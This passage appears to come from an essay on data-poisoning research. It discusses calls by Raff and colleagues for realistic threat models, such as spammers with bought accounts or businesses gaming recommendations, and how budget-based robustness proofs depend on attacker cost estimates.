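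Raff and colleagues want researchers to test attacks and defences on whole systems, with attackers whose goals and means resemble those of real ones. The cases above suggest that such attackers might be spammers with thousands of bought accounts, or a business that wants to appear first in a list of recommendations. Neither needs to compute the most damaging data point, as attackers in many experiments do. A proof that covers every attack within a budget also covers clumsy ones, so its realism depends mainly on the budget. Operators could help by publishing estimates of the share of a stream that an attacker can supply, for how long and at what price. Black-market prices for accounts already provide some of this information.
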